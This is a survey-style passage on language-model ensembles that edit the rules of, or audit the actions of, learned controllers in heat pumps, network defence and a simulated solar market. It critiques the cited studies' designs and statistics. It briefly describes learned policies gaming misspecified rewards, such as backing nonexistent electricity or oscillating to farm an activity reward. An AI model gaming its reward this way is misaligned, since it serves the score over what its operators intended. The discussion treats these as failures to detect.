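# Language-model ensembles as reviewers of learned controllers: reliability, auditability and failure modes

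## Learned controllers, their editable rules and the review layer

A controller is a device or program that reads sensors and sets machinery accordingly, such as a thermostat, a cruise control or the software that times traffic lights. Engineers write most controllers by hand, as formulas and if-then rules. A learned controller instead gets its central decision rule from training. This rule, called the learned control policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps the controller's observations to actions. Engineers seldom let the policy run alone, because nobody wrote it by hand. They add explicit rules that forbid some actions, limit others and hand over to a simpler controller when a reading goes out of range. In some recent designs, large language models propose changes to those rules, vet the changes, or check the controller's actions. The part of the system that does this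 is called the review layer. When it combines the outputs of several model calls, those calls form an ensemble. The few direct measurements of such layers are recent and mostly from simulation.

### How training produces a policy

A heat pump makes a good small example. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for a simulated house in Brussels with floor heating. Every 15 minutes the policy receives an observation of 27 numbers. They include the distance of the room temperature from the upper and lower comfort limits, the time, the last compressor setting, and forecasts of the weather and of the limits themselves up to 12 hours ahead. The policy returns an action, a compressor level between 0 (off) and 1 (full power). The simulator then advances the house by a quarter of an hour and computes a reward:

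*r* = −*ℓ* − *w* × *c*

Here *ℓ* is the electricity used, scaled so that ordinary heating gives a value of about 1, *c* is how many degrees the room is outside the comfort band, and *w* is a fixed number that sets how much discomfort counts relative to electricity.

Reinforcement learning turns such rewards into a policy. The network starts with random weights (the numbers on its connections), so it heats arbitrarily at first. In the variants used here, a second network, the critic, learns from recorded steps to estimate the total reward that follows a given action in a given situation. Distant rewards count slightly less than near ones in this total. The training program shifts the policy's weights slightly towards actions with higher estimates, collects more steps, and repeats. Liebeskind and colleagues ran 1.2 million steps per policy, equivalent to about 34 years of heating, in roughly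 ten minutes on one graphics processor.

The designers' wishes affect this process only through the reward, so the value of *w* matters a great deal. At *w* = 0.02, the bottom of the range, a quarter of an hour spent one degree too cold lowers the reward by 0.02, while a quarter of an hour of ordinary heating lowers it by about 1. Leaving the heat pump off therefore scores better, and the house averages about seven degrees outside its comfort band over a two-week test. That is about 2,390 kelvin-hours of discomfort (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the band for one hour), compared with about 13 at *w* = 2.

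Learned policies run in a few real homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, ran one for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The policy used 20.9% less heat-pump energy than a constant setting, with a wide confidence interval (2.6 to 38.3%), and the occupants reported discomfort three times. All the earlier peer-reviewed residential trials that Mulayim and colleagues could find totaled 43 days.

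### Why nobody can read the weights

An engineer could print all 72,704 connection weights in the Brussels policy, which is tiny by current standards, but no single weight stands for "start heating before the family comes home". The behaviour comes from all the weights together, and a second training run from a different random start reaches much the same behaviour with different numbers. Comparing two versions of a network shows tens of thousands of changed numbers, rather than the changed line a text file would show, and gives no indication of which nights will be colder.

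A reviewer cannot predict a learned controller's behaviour from its reward alone, because the same reward can produce opposite behaviour. In *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle*, Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) added a penalty for every compressor start to a heat-pump reward. They then trained two policies, each with a different standard algorithm, keeping the reward, observations and network sizes the same. One policy kept the compressor running throughout the coldest test period, with no restarts. The other started it 4.29 times a day, compared with 1.07 for the test case's ordinary controller. The contrast holds even though the zero is somewhat generous. Ahmed and colleagues counted any level above 0.1% of capacity as "on", but real variable-speed compressors cannot run below 10 to 20%.

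The remaining option is to probe the policy from outside. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation and ran it unchanged in an occupied house in Madrid. They call the policy a black box and examined it with SHAP, which assigns each input a share in the output. Indoor temperature, humidity and the time appeared influential, while wind appeared negligible. The temperatures occupants requested also appeared to matter little, but only because the simulation had held them constant. This kind of probe describes the policy only on the data used to test it, and any reviewer working from such summaries inherits that weakness.

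### The rule set

The rule set consists of the explicit, editable settings around the policy: allowed actions, thresholds, reward weights and limits. People can read it, compare two versions line by line and restore the old one. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network-defense system that puts the same kinds of settings in a single object, which language models are allowed to edit.

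An action mask removes actions from a policy's choices under stated conditions. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a policy that would choose each of three actions with probability 1/3. If a mask forbids one action, that action's probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 1/2 each. For the heat pump, a mask might forbid compressor levels above 0.5 at night because of the noise. This would reduce the heat the house gets without changing what the network computes.

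A threshold is the value at which a rule switches on. For example, an engineer might write a rule that an ordinary thermostat takes over from the policy below 17 °C. Raising the threshold to 19 °C makes the thermostat take over more often. *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems* (2025) describes the same arrangement in a particle accelerator, where a frozen policy sets 22 magnets and a coded rule passes control to another method when the beam would spread beyond 70% of the allowed radius. Conventional building control also uses many thresholds. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) mentions the "zero energy band", a temperature range within which neither heating nor cooling may run.

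Rate limits cap how far or how often an action may change. Manjavacas and colleagues let their policy act only twice an hour, after testing rates of up to twelve times an hour, because frequent compressor starts wear out the machine. *FreeSpeed* (2026), a paper on running robot policies faster, limits its real robot to 35 millimetres and 60 milliradians of movement per step. The paper notes that clipping each component of a movement separately may change the movement's direction as well as its size. In its simulations, 59.7% of actions at double speed exceeded the original bound.

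A new mask, threshold or rate limit can take effect at the next step, but a new reward weight requires further training. The weight *w* appears only in the training formula, so editing it does not change a finished heat-pump policy. Liebeskind and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for each of their twelve values. Jamshidi and colleagues report gains "without retraining RL parameters", but their policies keep training while the system runs, and a new reward weight can affect behaviour only through that training.

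One way around this is to train a policy that takes the reward weights as an extra input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) does this for traffic signals, so that an operator can shift priorities without further training. The method works only if the policy responds to the weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a policy can ignore them and still score well on the usual measures, because those scores depend on the range of outcomes the policy can reach, not on whether a given weight leads to the matching outcome.

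Rules can improve a controller or make it worse, depending on the task. In one task of Stappert and colleagues, a policy could switch off air conditioning three times a day to keep electricity demand under a ceiling. Without a mask, it never succeeded in 100 trials. With perfect forecasts and a mask that allowed switching off only when forecast demand was high, it always succeeded. But in a stock-ordering task where lost sales cost little and delivery times were random, the unmasked policy had the lowest average cost, 3.27 against 3.56 and 3.79 for the two masked policies. The two masked policies had trained with their masks in place. A mask added after training may push a policy into situations it never met in training.

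### Language models as reviewers

A large language model is a neural network trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It writes by making that prediction repeatedly, and further training on human feedback makes it follow instructions. It is as opaque as the heat-pump policy and vastly larger. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, add that the same prompt can yield different outputs and that a plausible output can be wrong. A language model therefore contributes text that people can read and dispute, rather than a transparent mechanism.

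Ensembles of such models come in three forms, which differ in how errors travel:

- In a **role pipeline** the members do different jobs in sequence, such as diagnosing a problem, drafting an edit, testing it and judging it. A wrong diagnosis at the start can shape everything after it.
- In a **panel** the members judge the same item separately, and a voting rule combines the verdicts. The majority can correct a lone mistake, provided the members do not all make it.
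- In a **discussion** the members read one another's answers and may revise their own before a final verdict. An argument that one member missed can reach it this way, and so can a persuasive error.

Designers can build a review ensemble from one model in several roles or from several different models. When one model fills every role, the instructions change from call to call, but the training and its gaps stay the same. If the model tends to misread a column of kelvin-hours as temperatures, the call that drafts an edit and the call that judges it are both liable to do so. Different models are not fully independent, since developers train them on overlapping text, but they make it more likely that a mistake peculiar to one model will be checked by a reviewer that does not share it.

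A review layer can change the rules slowly, using evidence from many past steps, or review the policy's actions quickly enough to be useful. Jamshidi and colleagues give their language models only the slow job and let the trained policies choose each action. Speed is one reason for such a division. Du and Chan put the timescale of the inner control loop at milliseconds and that of the language model at seconds to minutes. How much this difference matters depends on the machine. A heat pump that acts every 15 minutes leaves ample time for a model to check each action first, but a robot arm may have moved many times before the model answers, in which case its reviewers can only examine recorded actions or a small selection of them.

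Reviewers can make the same two errors in both jobs. One is a false approval, in which they let through a harmful edit or action. For example, they might use data from a mild week to approve an edit that caps the compressor at 0.4 to save electricity. The house would then not stay warm during a frost.

A false rejection occurs when the reviewers block or alter a sound edit or action. The Brussels house is empty on weekdays until 20:00, and a good policy starts warming the floor before then. A reviewer with only the current readings would see electricity heating an empty house and might well stop it. That would make the house less comfortable when the occupants return. The ordinary controller in that study had no forecasts and did not heat ahead, and half of its discomfort (29.3 of 59.1 kelvin-hours) fell within two hours of a change in the comfort limits.

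False approvals and false rejections need separate counts, because a reviewer that rejects everything never makes a false approval. Their consequences also differ between reviewing actions and reviewing rule edits. A heat pump takes 96 actions a day, so a false-rejection rate of 1% would block about one sound action daily, and the floor changes temperature slowly, which would hide most of the effect. A harmful edit, once approved, governs 672 actions in a week.

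### Where the idea came from, and what engineers hope for

In 2023, Eureka used a language model to write reward functions for robots as program code and revise them based on training results. Other projects used language models to tune conventional controllers. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes ControlAgent, in which a model proposes controller settings, an ordinary program calculates how they perform, and the result goes into the next prompt. ControlAgent succeeded on nearly all its benchmark tasks, but only for linear systems whose behaviour does not change over time. Its successor, AgenticControl, was an early role pipeline that split the work among an actor, a critic and a juror. Later work placed models above running controllers as slow supervisors that adjust targets, constraints and thresholds.

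Language models are attractive as reviewers partly because evidence about a controller rarely comes in one format. In the Madrid house, Manjavacas and colleagues traced odd humidity readings to showers taken with the bathroom door open. They also found valve relays losing their Wi-Fi connection, and occupants who kept adjusting the heating because the floor responded slowly. A fixed formula over sensor values would have trouble connecting this evidence, but a model that reads logs, maintenance notes and complaints together might manage it. Engineers also hope the model will give reasons for its edits, so that a person can object to an edit on its merits. However, these reasons are also generated text and may not describe what produced the verdict.

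Editable rules could also let engineers change a controller's behaviour without retraining it. For small policies that train in ten minutes, the labour this saves matters more than the computing time. The Madrid engineers had to go back to their simulation and retrain because two of its simulated sensor readings were not available in the real house, and they later rebuilt part of the building model to reproduce the humidity. Editing a mask or a threshold avoids much of that work, but the controller still needs testing because the old policy has never run under the new rule.

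## How an ensemble proposes and tests changes to a controller's rules

Changing a rule is quicker than retraining a policy, but somebody has to choose which rule to change and check that the change does no harm. Jamshidi and colleagues have published the fullest account of a system that gives this job to language models. The system protects a network of small connected devices, such as sensors, from hostile traffic. Trained policies at the network's switches react to the traffic from moment to moment. At much longer intervals, language models in four roles edit one rule set that all the policies share.

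### A defence that can overload its own network

In software-defined networking, one central program writes the forwarding rules for all the switches. Engineers call this program the controller. It is ordinary software, separate from the learned policies, so "central controller" is a safer name for it. When a switch receives traffic that matches no rule, it sends a request to the central controller, which replies with a new rule. The central controller can process only so many requests in each time step, and the rest wait. The backlog *d* follows a simple formula:

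*d*(next step) = max(0, *d* + requests − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the number of requests the central controller can process per step. If *μ* is 100, four switches sending 24 requests each per step create no backlog, but at 26 each the backlog grows by four requests per step until the attack ends.

Each switch has its own policy, which reads nine local measurements, including traffic rate, queue length and the variety of traffic sources. The policy then picks one of six actions: allow the traffic, raise an alert, copy the traffic to a monitor, limit its rate, drop it or quarantine it. The last three need new rules from the central controller, so the strongest defences use the same capacity that an attack uses up. Jamshidi and colleagues model the resulting delay by adding *κ* × log(1 + *d*) to the switch's queue, where *d* is the backlog and *κ* depends on the action. *κ* is 0 for allowing traffic,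 0.15 for copying it, 0.65 for dropping it and 0.90 for quarantining it. At a backlog of 41, dropping traffic adds about 2.4 to the queue and copying it adds about 0.6.

Each policy reads only its own switch, so its input does not include the backlog. A switch under attack may therefore drop flow after flow and stop most of the attack, but slow down every other switch. The shared rule set, which is meant to prevent this, has four parts: an action mask, thresholds that mark overload, the reward weights, and a mixed group of caps, action costs and fallback actions. After a policy picks an action, a coded filter checks it against the mask and runs a fallback action instead if the mask forbids it. The language models may edit any of the four parts within set ranges, but they cannot choose a switch's action or alter a policy's connection weights.

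### Four roles and what each one reads

At fixed intervals, a coded routine condenses the latest stretch of operation into a bundle of evidence. It contains queue peaks, the rate of rule changes, lost requests, delays, false alarms and missed attacks. (An emulated network can count missed attacks because it generated them; a live one usually cannot.) The bundle then goes to the roles, which the study defines by their inputs and outputs:

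| Role | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The current rule set and the evidence | A diagnosis, such as a saturated central controller |
| Compiler | The diagnosis | A machine-readable edit |
| Red-Team | The evidence | A set of stress tests |
| Judge | The current and edited rule sets, and the difference in their test results | Approval or rejection, with an explanation |

All four roles run on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so a misreading specific to that model can go undetected at every step. A stronger model might well propose better edits.

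The definitions give some roles too little information. The Compiler receives only the diagnosis. If the Critic doesn't mention that a similar mask already exists, the Compiler can't take it into account, and later code has to resolve the overlap.

A bigger problem is that the Red-Team is not given the edit. Its tests can target failures from the last stretch of operation, but not failures the edit might cause. Suppose an edit forbids quarantine during overload. The obvious attack is to cause an overload and then send traffic that only quarantine would stop, but the Red-Team would test this only by chance.

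Jamshidi and colleagues' system diagram also includes a fifth role, Memory, but the formal definitions give it no inputs or outputs. The Critic's listed inputs include no record of earlier rounds either, so the pipeline as written could propose an edit that it had already rejected in an earlier round.

### Merging, testing and accepting an edit

Code merges the edit into a copy of the current rule set without using a language model. It removes duplicates, puts hard constraints ahead of softer preferences, and clips each changed value to its permitted range. If two constraints conflict during overload, the more restrictive one takes precedence, provided it is feasible. A mask that turns out to be too strict may therefore be harder to remove than it was to add, because under overload a new restriction can displace an old permission, but a new permission cannot displace an old restriction.

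Clipping limits the size of an edit, which is useful only if small edits have small effects. According to Du and Chan, a bounded error by the language model produces a bounded error in the controller's output if that output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the controller's settings. Reward weights and gains may meet this condition, at least roughly, but masks do not. For example, when the backlog is 41, moving a mask's threshold from 40 to 42 changes dropping traffic from forbidden to allowed. Even small edits therefore require a test of what the merged rules do.

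The system first runs the current and edited rules through the same stress tests with the same random seeds, and subtracts the current rules' result from the edited rules' result on each measure. It then applies two coded checks. One is the hard-safety check, a fixed program that looks for contradictions within the merged rules and compares them with the central controller's capacity, the feasible actions and the permitted threshold ranges. An edit that left a switch with no permitted action would presumably fail this check.

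The other check applies three limits to the differences in the stress-test results:

- Δ*F1* ≥ −*ε*₁
- Δ*delay* ≤ *ε*₂
- Δ*backlog* ≤ *ε*₃

*F1* is a detection score between 0 and 1 that falls with both false alarms and missed attacks. Macro-F1, used here, averages this score over the classes of traffic. The delay is the round-trip time that 95% of measurements stay below, and each *ε* is a small tolerance. Jamshidi and colleagues call this a non-regression test because it requires only that the new rules perform no worse than the old ones, within the tolerance.

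The test has two gaps. First, the stress tests also measure the number of rule changes and the drop rate, but neither has a limit, so an edit that doubled the number of rule changes would pass as long as the backlog stayed within tolerance. Second, the test compares each edit with the current rules, so small losses can accumulate. Eleven consecutive edits could each lower *F1* by the full tolerance and still pass, leaving the system eleven tolerances below its starting point. Comparing each edit with the original rules as well would detect this loss.

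The Judge comes last, and the study describes its power in two incompatible ways. In the algorithm, an edit takes effect only if it passes the hard-safety check and the non-regression test and the Judge approves it. In the deployment equation, which omits the Judge, an edit takes effect if and only if it passes the coded checks.

If the equation is right, only the Judge's explanation is useful, because its verdict changes nothing, whereas the algorithm lets the Judge veto an edit. In both versions, an edit that fails a check is rejected whatever the Judge decides. The veto could be useful because the Judge receives results for rule changes and dropped traffic, which the coded limits ignore, but it could also block a sound edit for a bad reason. The reported results give no sign of either. Jamshidi and colleagues define a rejected valid edit as one that failed the coded criteria, which leaves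 no category for an edit that only the Judge stopped.

The old rules stay in force whenever a step fails, whether because of a malformed edit, an unresolved conflict, a failed check or a language-model service that does not respond. An accepted edit takes effect at the next checkpoint, so each batch of training data comes from a single rule set. Failing closed protects against bad edits, but the old rules are safe only if they still suit the traffic. If an attacker can exploit an existing mask, every rejected edit leaves that weakness open for another round.

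### One edit from diagnosis to verdict

A printed trace shows the pipeline at step 37 of episode 214. A burst of synchronized traffic has pushed the backlog to 41, and several new forwarding rules are waiting to take effect. The policies at some switches choose heavy actions such as dropping traffic. The mask already in force forbids such actions during overload, so the filter blocks them.

The Critic diagnoses overload that delays new rules, and notes a risk of longer delays "under frequent masking". The Compiler's edit tightens the mask on heavy actions whenever the backlog exceeds 40 or the pressure on a switch's rule table exceeds 0.75, and it raises the reward weight on the central controller's load. More masking is a slightly odd remedy, since the Critic associates frequent masking with longer delays, but it does address the backlog directly. The edit passes the hard-safety check and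 the non-regression test, the Judge approves it, and the system schedules it for the next checkpoint.

If the Compiler had chosen a threshold of 5 instead of 40, the backlog might exceed it in any busy period, and the switches would then lose their strongest defences much of the time. More attacks would get through, *F1* would fall by more than the tolerance, and the system would reject the edit. A new mask with a threshold of 400 would almost never apply, so all three differences would be close to zero. The edit would pass despite being useless, because a non-regression test rejects only edits that make results worse by more than the tolerance.

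The stress tests may not have really tested the second part of the edit. Reward weights affect a policy only through further training, so unless the policies also train during the stress tests, a new weight cannot change the results and any value within the permitted range will pass. The weight's effects would appear only later, in live operation.

The trace ends with the backlog falling from 41 to 39 and describes this as "safe adaptation" by the governance layer. The new edit cannot have caused that fall, because it had not yet taken effect. The old mask may have caused it, or the burst may have been ending. Du and Chan point out that a language model's output always reflects the state of the system before the model began computing. Here the stress tests and the wait for a checkpoint add to that lag. The method suits problems that recur, since the burst that prompts an edit may well be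 over before the new rule applies.

### What the results support

Jamshidi and colleagues evaluated 25 edits, of which the system accepted 11 and rejected 14. The rejected edits had seven hard-safety violations among them, and the accepted edits had none. On average, accepted edits raised *F1* by 0.006 and the delay by 0.12 milliseconds, while rejected edits lowered *F1* by 0.028 and raised the delay by 2.14 milliseconds. They tested both differences for statistical significance and described them as a large separation between "beneficial and destabilizing policy edits".

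These comparisons are circular. The system rejected edits for lowering *F1*, raising the delay or violating hard safety, and the study then found that rejected edits had lower *F1*, higher delays and more violations. Even if the edits had been random, the accepted ones would have looked better on these measures. The absence of violations among accepted edits shows that the code applied the filter as written. Learning whether the filter picks good edits would require testing the accepted ones on new attacks that were not used in the selection, and ideally testing some of the rejected ones too.

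The raw proposals were unreliable. More than half of the 25 edits failed, and, assuming one violation per edit, more than a quarter broke a hard limit. This is a good reason not to let a model like gpt-4o-mini edit such rules without coded checks.

The detection results are harder to interpret because the reported gains differ. The mean *F1* was 0.785 with the full system and 0.773 with the policies alone, a gain of 1.6%. The abstract reports a 9.1% gain over "unconstrained PPO" (proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that trains the policies), which would imply a baseline of about 0.72, well below 0.773. Another passage puts the gain from governance at 1.3%.

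The study lists three baselines: fixed thresholds, PPO without constraints, and PPO with constraints that nobody edits. If 0.773 is the figure for the constrained policies and 0.72 is the figure for the unconstrained ones, all the figures could be roughly right. In that case, though, the fixed constraints produced most of the improvement and the language models' edits added only a little.

The statistics do not resolve this either, because the reported test statistics do not match the reported averages. For the *F1* gain, the study reports a test statistic of 3.92 over what appear to be 40 observations, but the reported mean and standard deviation give about 2.5. For the difference in delay between accepted and rejected edits, it reports 5.31, but recomputing gives about 6.7. The errors do not all favour the system, which suggests carelessness more than bias, but they make it hard to rely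 on any one figure.

Overload matters more than detection in a system built to keep the central controller running. The claimed reduction in the share of episodes with catastrophic overload is large, from 11.6% to 2.3%, but it appears only in the abstract, without the number of episodes. The percentages would be the same if overloads fell from 5 in 43 episodes to 1 in 43, which would be weak evidence, or from 50 in 430 to 10 in 430, which would be strong evidence.

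Even a reliable before-and-after figure would not isolate the effect of the edits, because the policies kept learning throughout. Their reward penalizes pressure on the central controller, so overloads should become rarer with training even without edits to the rules. Jamshidi and colleagues take the falling rejection rate as a sign that the rule set was converging, but better-trained policies would also give the Critic less to object to. A cleaner experiment would freeze the policies and switch the edits on and off, or train two copies for the same length of time and edit the rules of only one. The baseline with unedited constraints comes close to the second design, but the abstract does not connect its overload figure to that baseline.

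The test network ran on one workstation. The table of settings lists *N* switches, *M* devices per switch and a review every *K* steps, but doesn't give their values. Without *K*, readers can't tell how much evidence each edit was based on or how long a bad edit would have stayed in force. The table also lists the central controller as "Ryu/ONOS/Floodlight", which are three different programs. The results by switch cover four switches, and a single mask that suits four may not suit four hundred.

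The most important missing comparison is with an editor that uses no language model, which Jamshidi and colleagues list as future work. An engineer could write the edit in the trace as a few lines of code that forbid actions that add to the backlog once it passes a limit. A program could also try random changes to the thresholds. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), which catalogues ways to limit a system's reliance on a language model, lists mutation and random sampling as substitutes for a model that proposes candidates. Sending 25 random edits through the same checks would have taken little effort. If 11 of them had passed and performance had improved as much, the improvement could be credited to the checks. A single call to gpt-4o-mini would have been another useful baseline, because the study doesn't show that four roles do better than one.

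### Evidence that separate roles help

The earlier *Auto MC-Reward* (2023) also divided this work among roles, using several language-model roles to write rewards for an agent in Minecraft. The Trajectory Analyzer read records of the agent's actions, and the Reward Designer rewrote the reward. The Analyzer detected that the agent was moving back and forth to collect a reward for activity without getting anywhere. In a later round, it found that the agent might be dying in lava, and the Designer raised the penalty for touching it. Both problems were clear from the agent's movements, so the Analyzer could detect them without information about how the reward worked.

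*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on roles. It used one model, Qwen3-Max, in three roles to write reward functions for simulated robots. An Explorer tries unusual ideas. A Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best reward so far, for example by rescaling a term that dominates the others. An Evolver combines parts of two good rewards. Each round produces 16 candidates, and the program trains a policy on each one and scores it on a measure that people chose in advance, such as running speed. A candidate enters a pool of the five best only if its policy scores higher than the weakest member's. After five rounds and 80 trained policies, the program selects the reward whose policy scored highest.

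This design selects candidates by the policies' measured performance, with no votes from language models, which avoids the confusion over what a Judge is for. The Guardian, despite its name, can propose candidates but not block them. The design takes far more compute than rerunning existing policies under a new mask, and it is practical only where training takes little compute and failure does no damage.

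Chang and colleagues compared their method with rival methods using the same model, including Eureka, which generates rewards without separate roles. They scaled the results on six tasks so that a reward written by human experts scores 1. Their method averaged 2.49, a tree-search method 2.15 and Eureka 1.46. These averages depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet, on which the human reward did badly and the new method scored about 8. Without that task, the averages are about 1.36, 1.26 and 1.13, which keeps the same order but with much smaller gaps.

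Chang and colleagues tested the roles more directly by removing parts of the system. On both tasks they used, performance fell when they removed the role specialization or any one of the roles. Changing the mix of roles over time also helped. On a pen-handling task, a schedule that began with mostly Explorers and ended with none reached a 90% success rate, compared with 73% for a constant mix.

The Explorer contributed even though its proposals were usually poor. On a task with a robot hand, its rewards scored 4.9 on average, against 18.8 for the Guardian's, partly because the Guardian starts from the best reward available and does more of its work in later rounds. But on a two-handed lifting task, every reward from the first round scored zero, and the Explorer found the first one that worked. A non-regression test like that of Jamshidi and colleagues would favour Guardian-like edits and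 reject most of an Explorer's. That is probably the right choice on a live network, but it makes the pipeline unlikely to find a very different and better rule set.

### Who decides whether a change is good

Both of these designs depend on people having chosen the right measures. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes a system that tries to avoid this dependence. A small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, reads a description of a robot and its task, proposes a way to measure success, and writes a program to rank policies by that measure. It does this three times. Each of the three programs then votes for one of eight candidate rewards, and the majority wins. The language model's judgement enters only when it writes the programs, because the votes are ordinary calculations.

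Averaged over ten complete runs, the resulting rewards did worse than the ones supplied with the simulator on all five tasks. Eureka's did too, even though it had human-written measures to guide it. The best of the ten runs beat the standard reward on three tasks: balancing a pole, running with a four-legged robot and opening a cabinet. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the method many times and keep the best result, but they used their own human-written measures to identify that result. That is a reasonable way to evaluate the method, but a user without such a measure would need another way to choose among ten rewards, most of them poor.

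*AgenticControl* (2025) keeps performance targets but lets language models decide whether a design has met them. Its six roles tune conventional controllers in simulation. A Selector picks the type of controller and the range for each setting, a Scenarist designs increasingly hard test conditions, and an Actor proposes values. A Critic compares the simulated performance with the targets, a Terminator decides whether to stop, and a Juror handles unclear cases. The Juror can also change the ranges that constrain the Actor. In the network-defence system, those ranges are fixed in code, so a model cannot reach a more extreme value by widening its own limits. AgenticControl's looser arrangement is defensible at the design stage, when an engineer can inspect the result before using it, but it would be a poor fit for a controller in operation.

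Some recent systems apply similar methods to the written rules of language-model agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to carry out tasks. These systems provide only indirect evidence about learned controllers, but they make different choices about who can block a change. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), two reviews check each new rule, and the system blocks the rule only if both report a violation. If either review returns no valid reply, the system does not block the rule. The network-defence system instead keeps the old rules when a model fails to answer.

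The permissive choice makes sense where mistakes are easy to undo. The system retests the agent after a set of edits and can revert a rule if the results fall short, then rerun the remaining edits once. It did this at three steps and kept the remaining edits at one of them. The rules covered matters such as airline baggage fees, and a bad one makes some test tasks fail. A bad mask on a live network, however, could cause an outage before any retest.

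*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* also gives its editor a list of previously blocked edits, a form of working memory that the network-defence pipeline, as described, lacks. *Organizational Control Layer* (2026), another system for agents, derives rules from past failures and runs the agents with and without each new rule before admitting it. It separates the authority to propose a rule from the authority to deploy it. Jamshidi and colleagues' algorithm achieves much the same separation because its coded checks control deployment, whatever the Judge does.

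Many of these safeguards also work with a single model. *Let the Agent Steer* (2026) uses one language model to adjust penalty weights in a ranking system. The model receives the 20 most recent episodes and the 30 most recent updates, and must cite specific episodes as evidence for each proposal. A program can confirm that a cited episode exists, but not that it supports the change. Code keeps each new weight between half and double the current one. Repeated doubling would still take a weight from 1,000 to 128,000 in seven rounds, so the code also sets a fixed minimum and maximum, for example 1,000 and 80,000.

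## How language models review a controller's actions

Actions come far more often than rule changes and leave less time for review, so some designs send a language model only the actions that code flags as risky. The model approves or replaces each one. *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026) tested this arrangement on a simulated solar electricity market, and its logs are detailed enough to show the arrangement's weaknesses.

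### A market with false electricity in it

The market covers 50 solar installations in five Chinese cities over 720 hours in April 2026. The weather data are real, and programs generate the rest, including an attack in which 1,800 of the 36,000 hourly output reports are false. Code marks false or physically impossible output as suspicious supply.

Every hour, a learned control policy sets three numbers. The liquidity share determines how much of the supply becomes available for trading. The reward share determines how much of the market's budget goes out as rewards, and the burn rate determines how many of the market's digital tokens it destroys, which lowers demand. The two shares together may not exceed 0.98. They also determine how far the market treats suspicious supply as real. With a reward share *α*, a liquidity share *ℓ* and suspicious supply *X*, the formulas are:

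- share of suspicious supply backed: *β* = (*α* + *ℓ*) / 0.98
- artificial liquidity = *ℓ* × *β* × *X*

Artificial liquidity is trading capacity with no electricity behind it. The training reward counts completed trades and subtracts several penalties, including a "physics penalty" for backing suspicious supply. Without that penalty the reward is misspecified, because a policy can raise its score by trading electricity that doesn't exist. Ou and colleagues trained policies with and without the physics penalty, using PPO, SAC and DQN, three standard algorithms.

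### Which actions the Auditor sees

One model, listed as ChatGPT 5.5 mini, serves as both Planner and Auditor and takes no part in training. At the start of each simulated day, the Planner reads a summary of supply, demand and risk. It then sets the review thresholds and a minimum and maximum for each of the policy's three numbers. Code clips every action to these bounds. The Auditor reviews a clipped action only if a trigger fires.

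Three hard triggers respond to market conditions. The thresholds varied from day to day, and these are rough averages:

- The violation rate, a measure of invalid reports, exceeds 0.14.
- Verified supply falls more than 10% short of demand.
- Slippage, a measure of how far trades move the price, exceeds 3.

A soft trigger responds to erratic control. It adds up the changes in the three numbers since the previous hour and fires when the total exceeds about 0.18.

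Hard triggers always lead to a review. Soft triggers do so only if some of the day's audit budget is left and a cooldown has passed since the last audit. With a two-hour cooldown, an audit at 09:00 would block a soft-triggered review at 10:00 but not a hard-triggered one.

The Auditor receives the current market data, the proposed and previous actions, and the Planner's instructions. It returns "approve" or "revise", a final action and a written reason. Code clips any replacement action to the market's limits and applies it, while the reason is only logged. An invalid reply ends the test run. That is acceptable in a benchmark, but a system operating in a live market would need a fallback.

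*Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (2026) describes many kinds of trigger as a single rule that calculates a risk measure from recent history and calls the model when the measure reaches a threshold. When the model is called therefore depends on the choice of measure. The solar market's hard triggers measure the state of the market, not the proposed action. The shortfall trigger's condition held in 44% of hours, or about ten and a half hours a day. That is close to the length of an April night, so this trigger probably fires mostly because it is dark.

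The published rule also doesn't match the logs. If hard triggers always lead to a review, the Auditor should have reviewed at least 44% of hours, but it reviewed 34 to 37% with the penalty-trained policies. Ou and colleagues don't explain the difference. The running code may have applied a stricter rule than the published one.

### One revised action

The paper reproduces one logged case, from 15:00 on a simulated day. The policy was trained with PPO but without the physics penalty, so training had not discouraged it from backing suspicious supply. It proposed a reward share of 0.049, a liquidity share of 0.931 and a burn rate of 0.200. The Auditor replaced these with 0.050, 0.200 and 0. The stated reason was that the violation rate had passed the threshold and a tighter allocation would limit exposure to unsafe supply.

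The proposed shares add up to 0.98, so under the formulas the policy would have backed all the suspicious supply and created artificial liquidity of 0.931*X*. After the revision, the market backed about 26% of the suspicious supply and created about 0.051*X* of artificial liquidity, roughly 95% less.

The revision also cut genuine electricity. Ou and colleagues list a "supply gap" of 1.97 among the risk signals, but a shortfall is negative in their formula, so 1.97 is a surplus, with verified supply nearly three times demand. A liquidity share of 0.200 would make only about 59% of that demand tradable. Some buyers therefore went without real electricity that was available, unless capacity left over from earlier hours covered the rest. A liquidity share of 0.34 would have met the whole demand and still cut artificial liquidity by about 86%. The Auditor was right to object to the action, but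 the revision may have been too severe.

### Results by policy

With the physics penalty in the reward, adding the Planner and Auditor had these average effects over 90 simulated days per policy:

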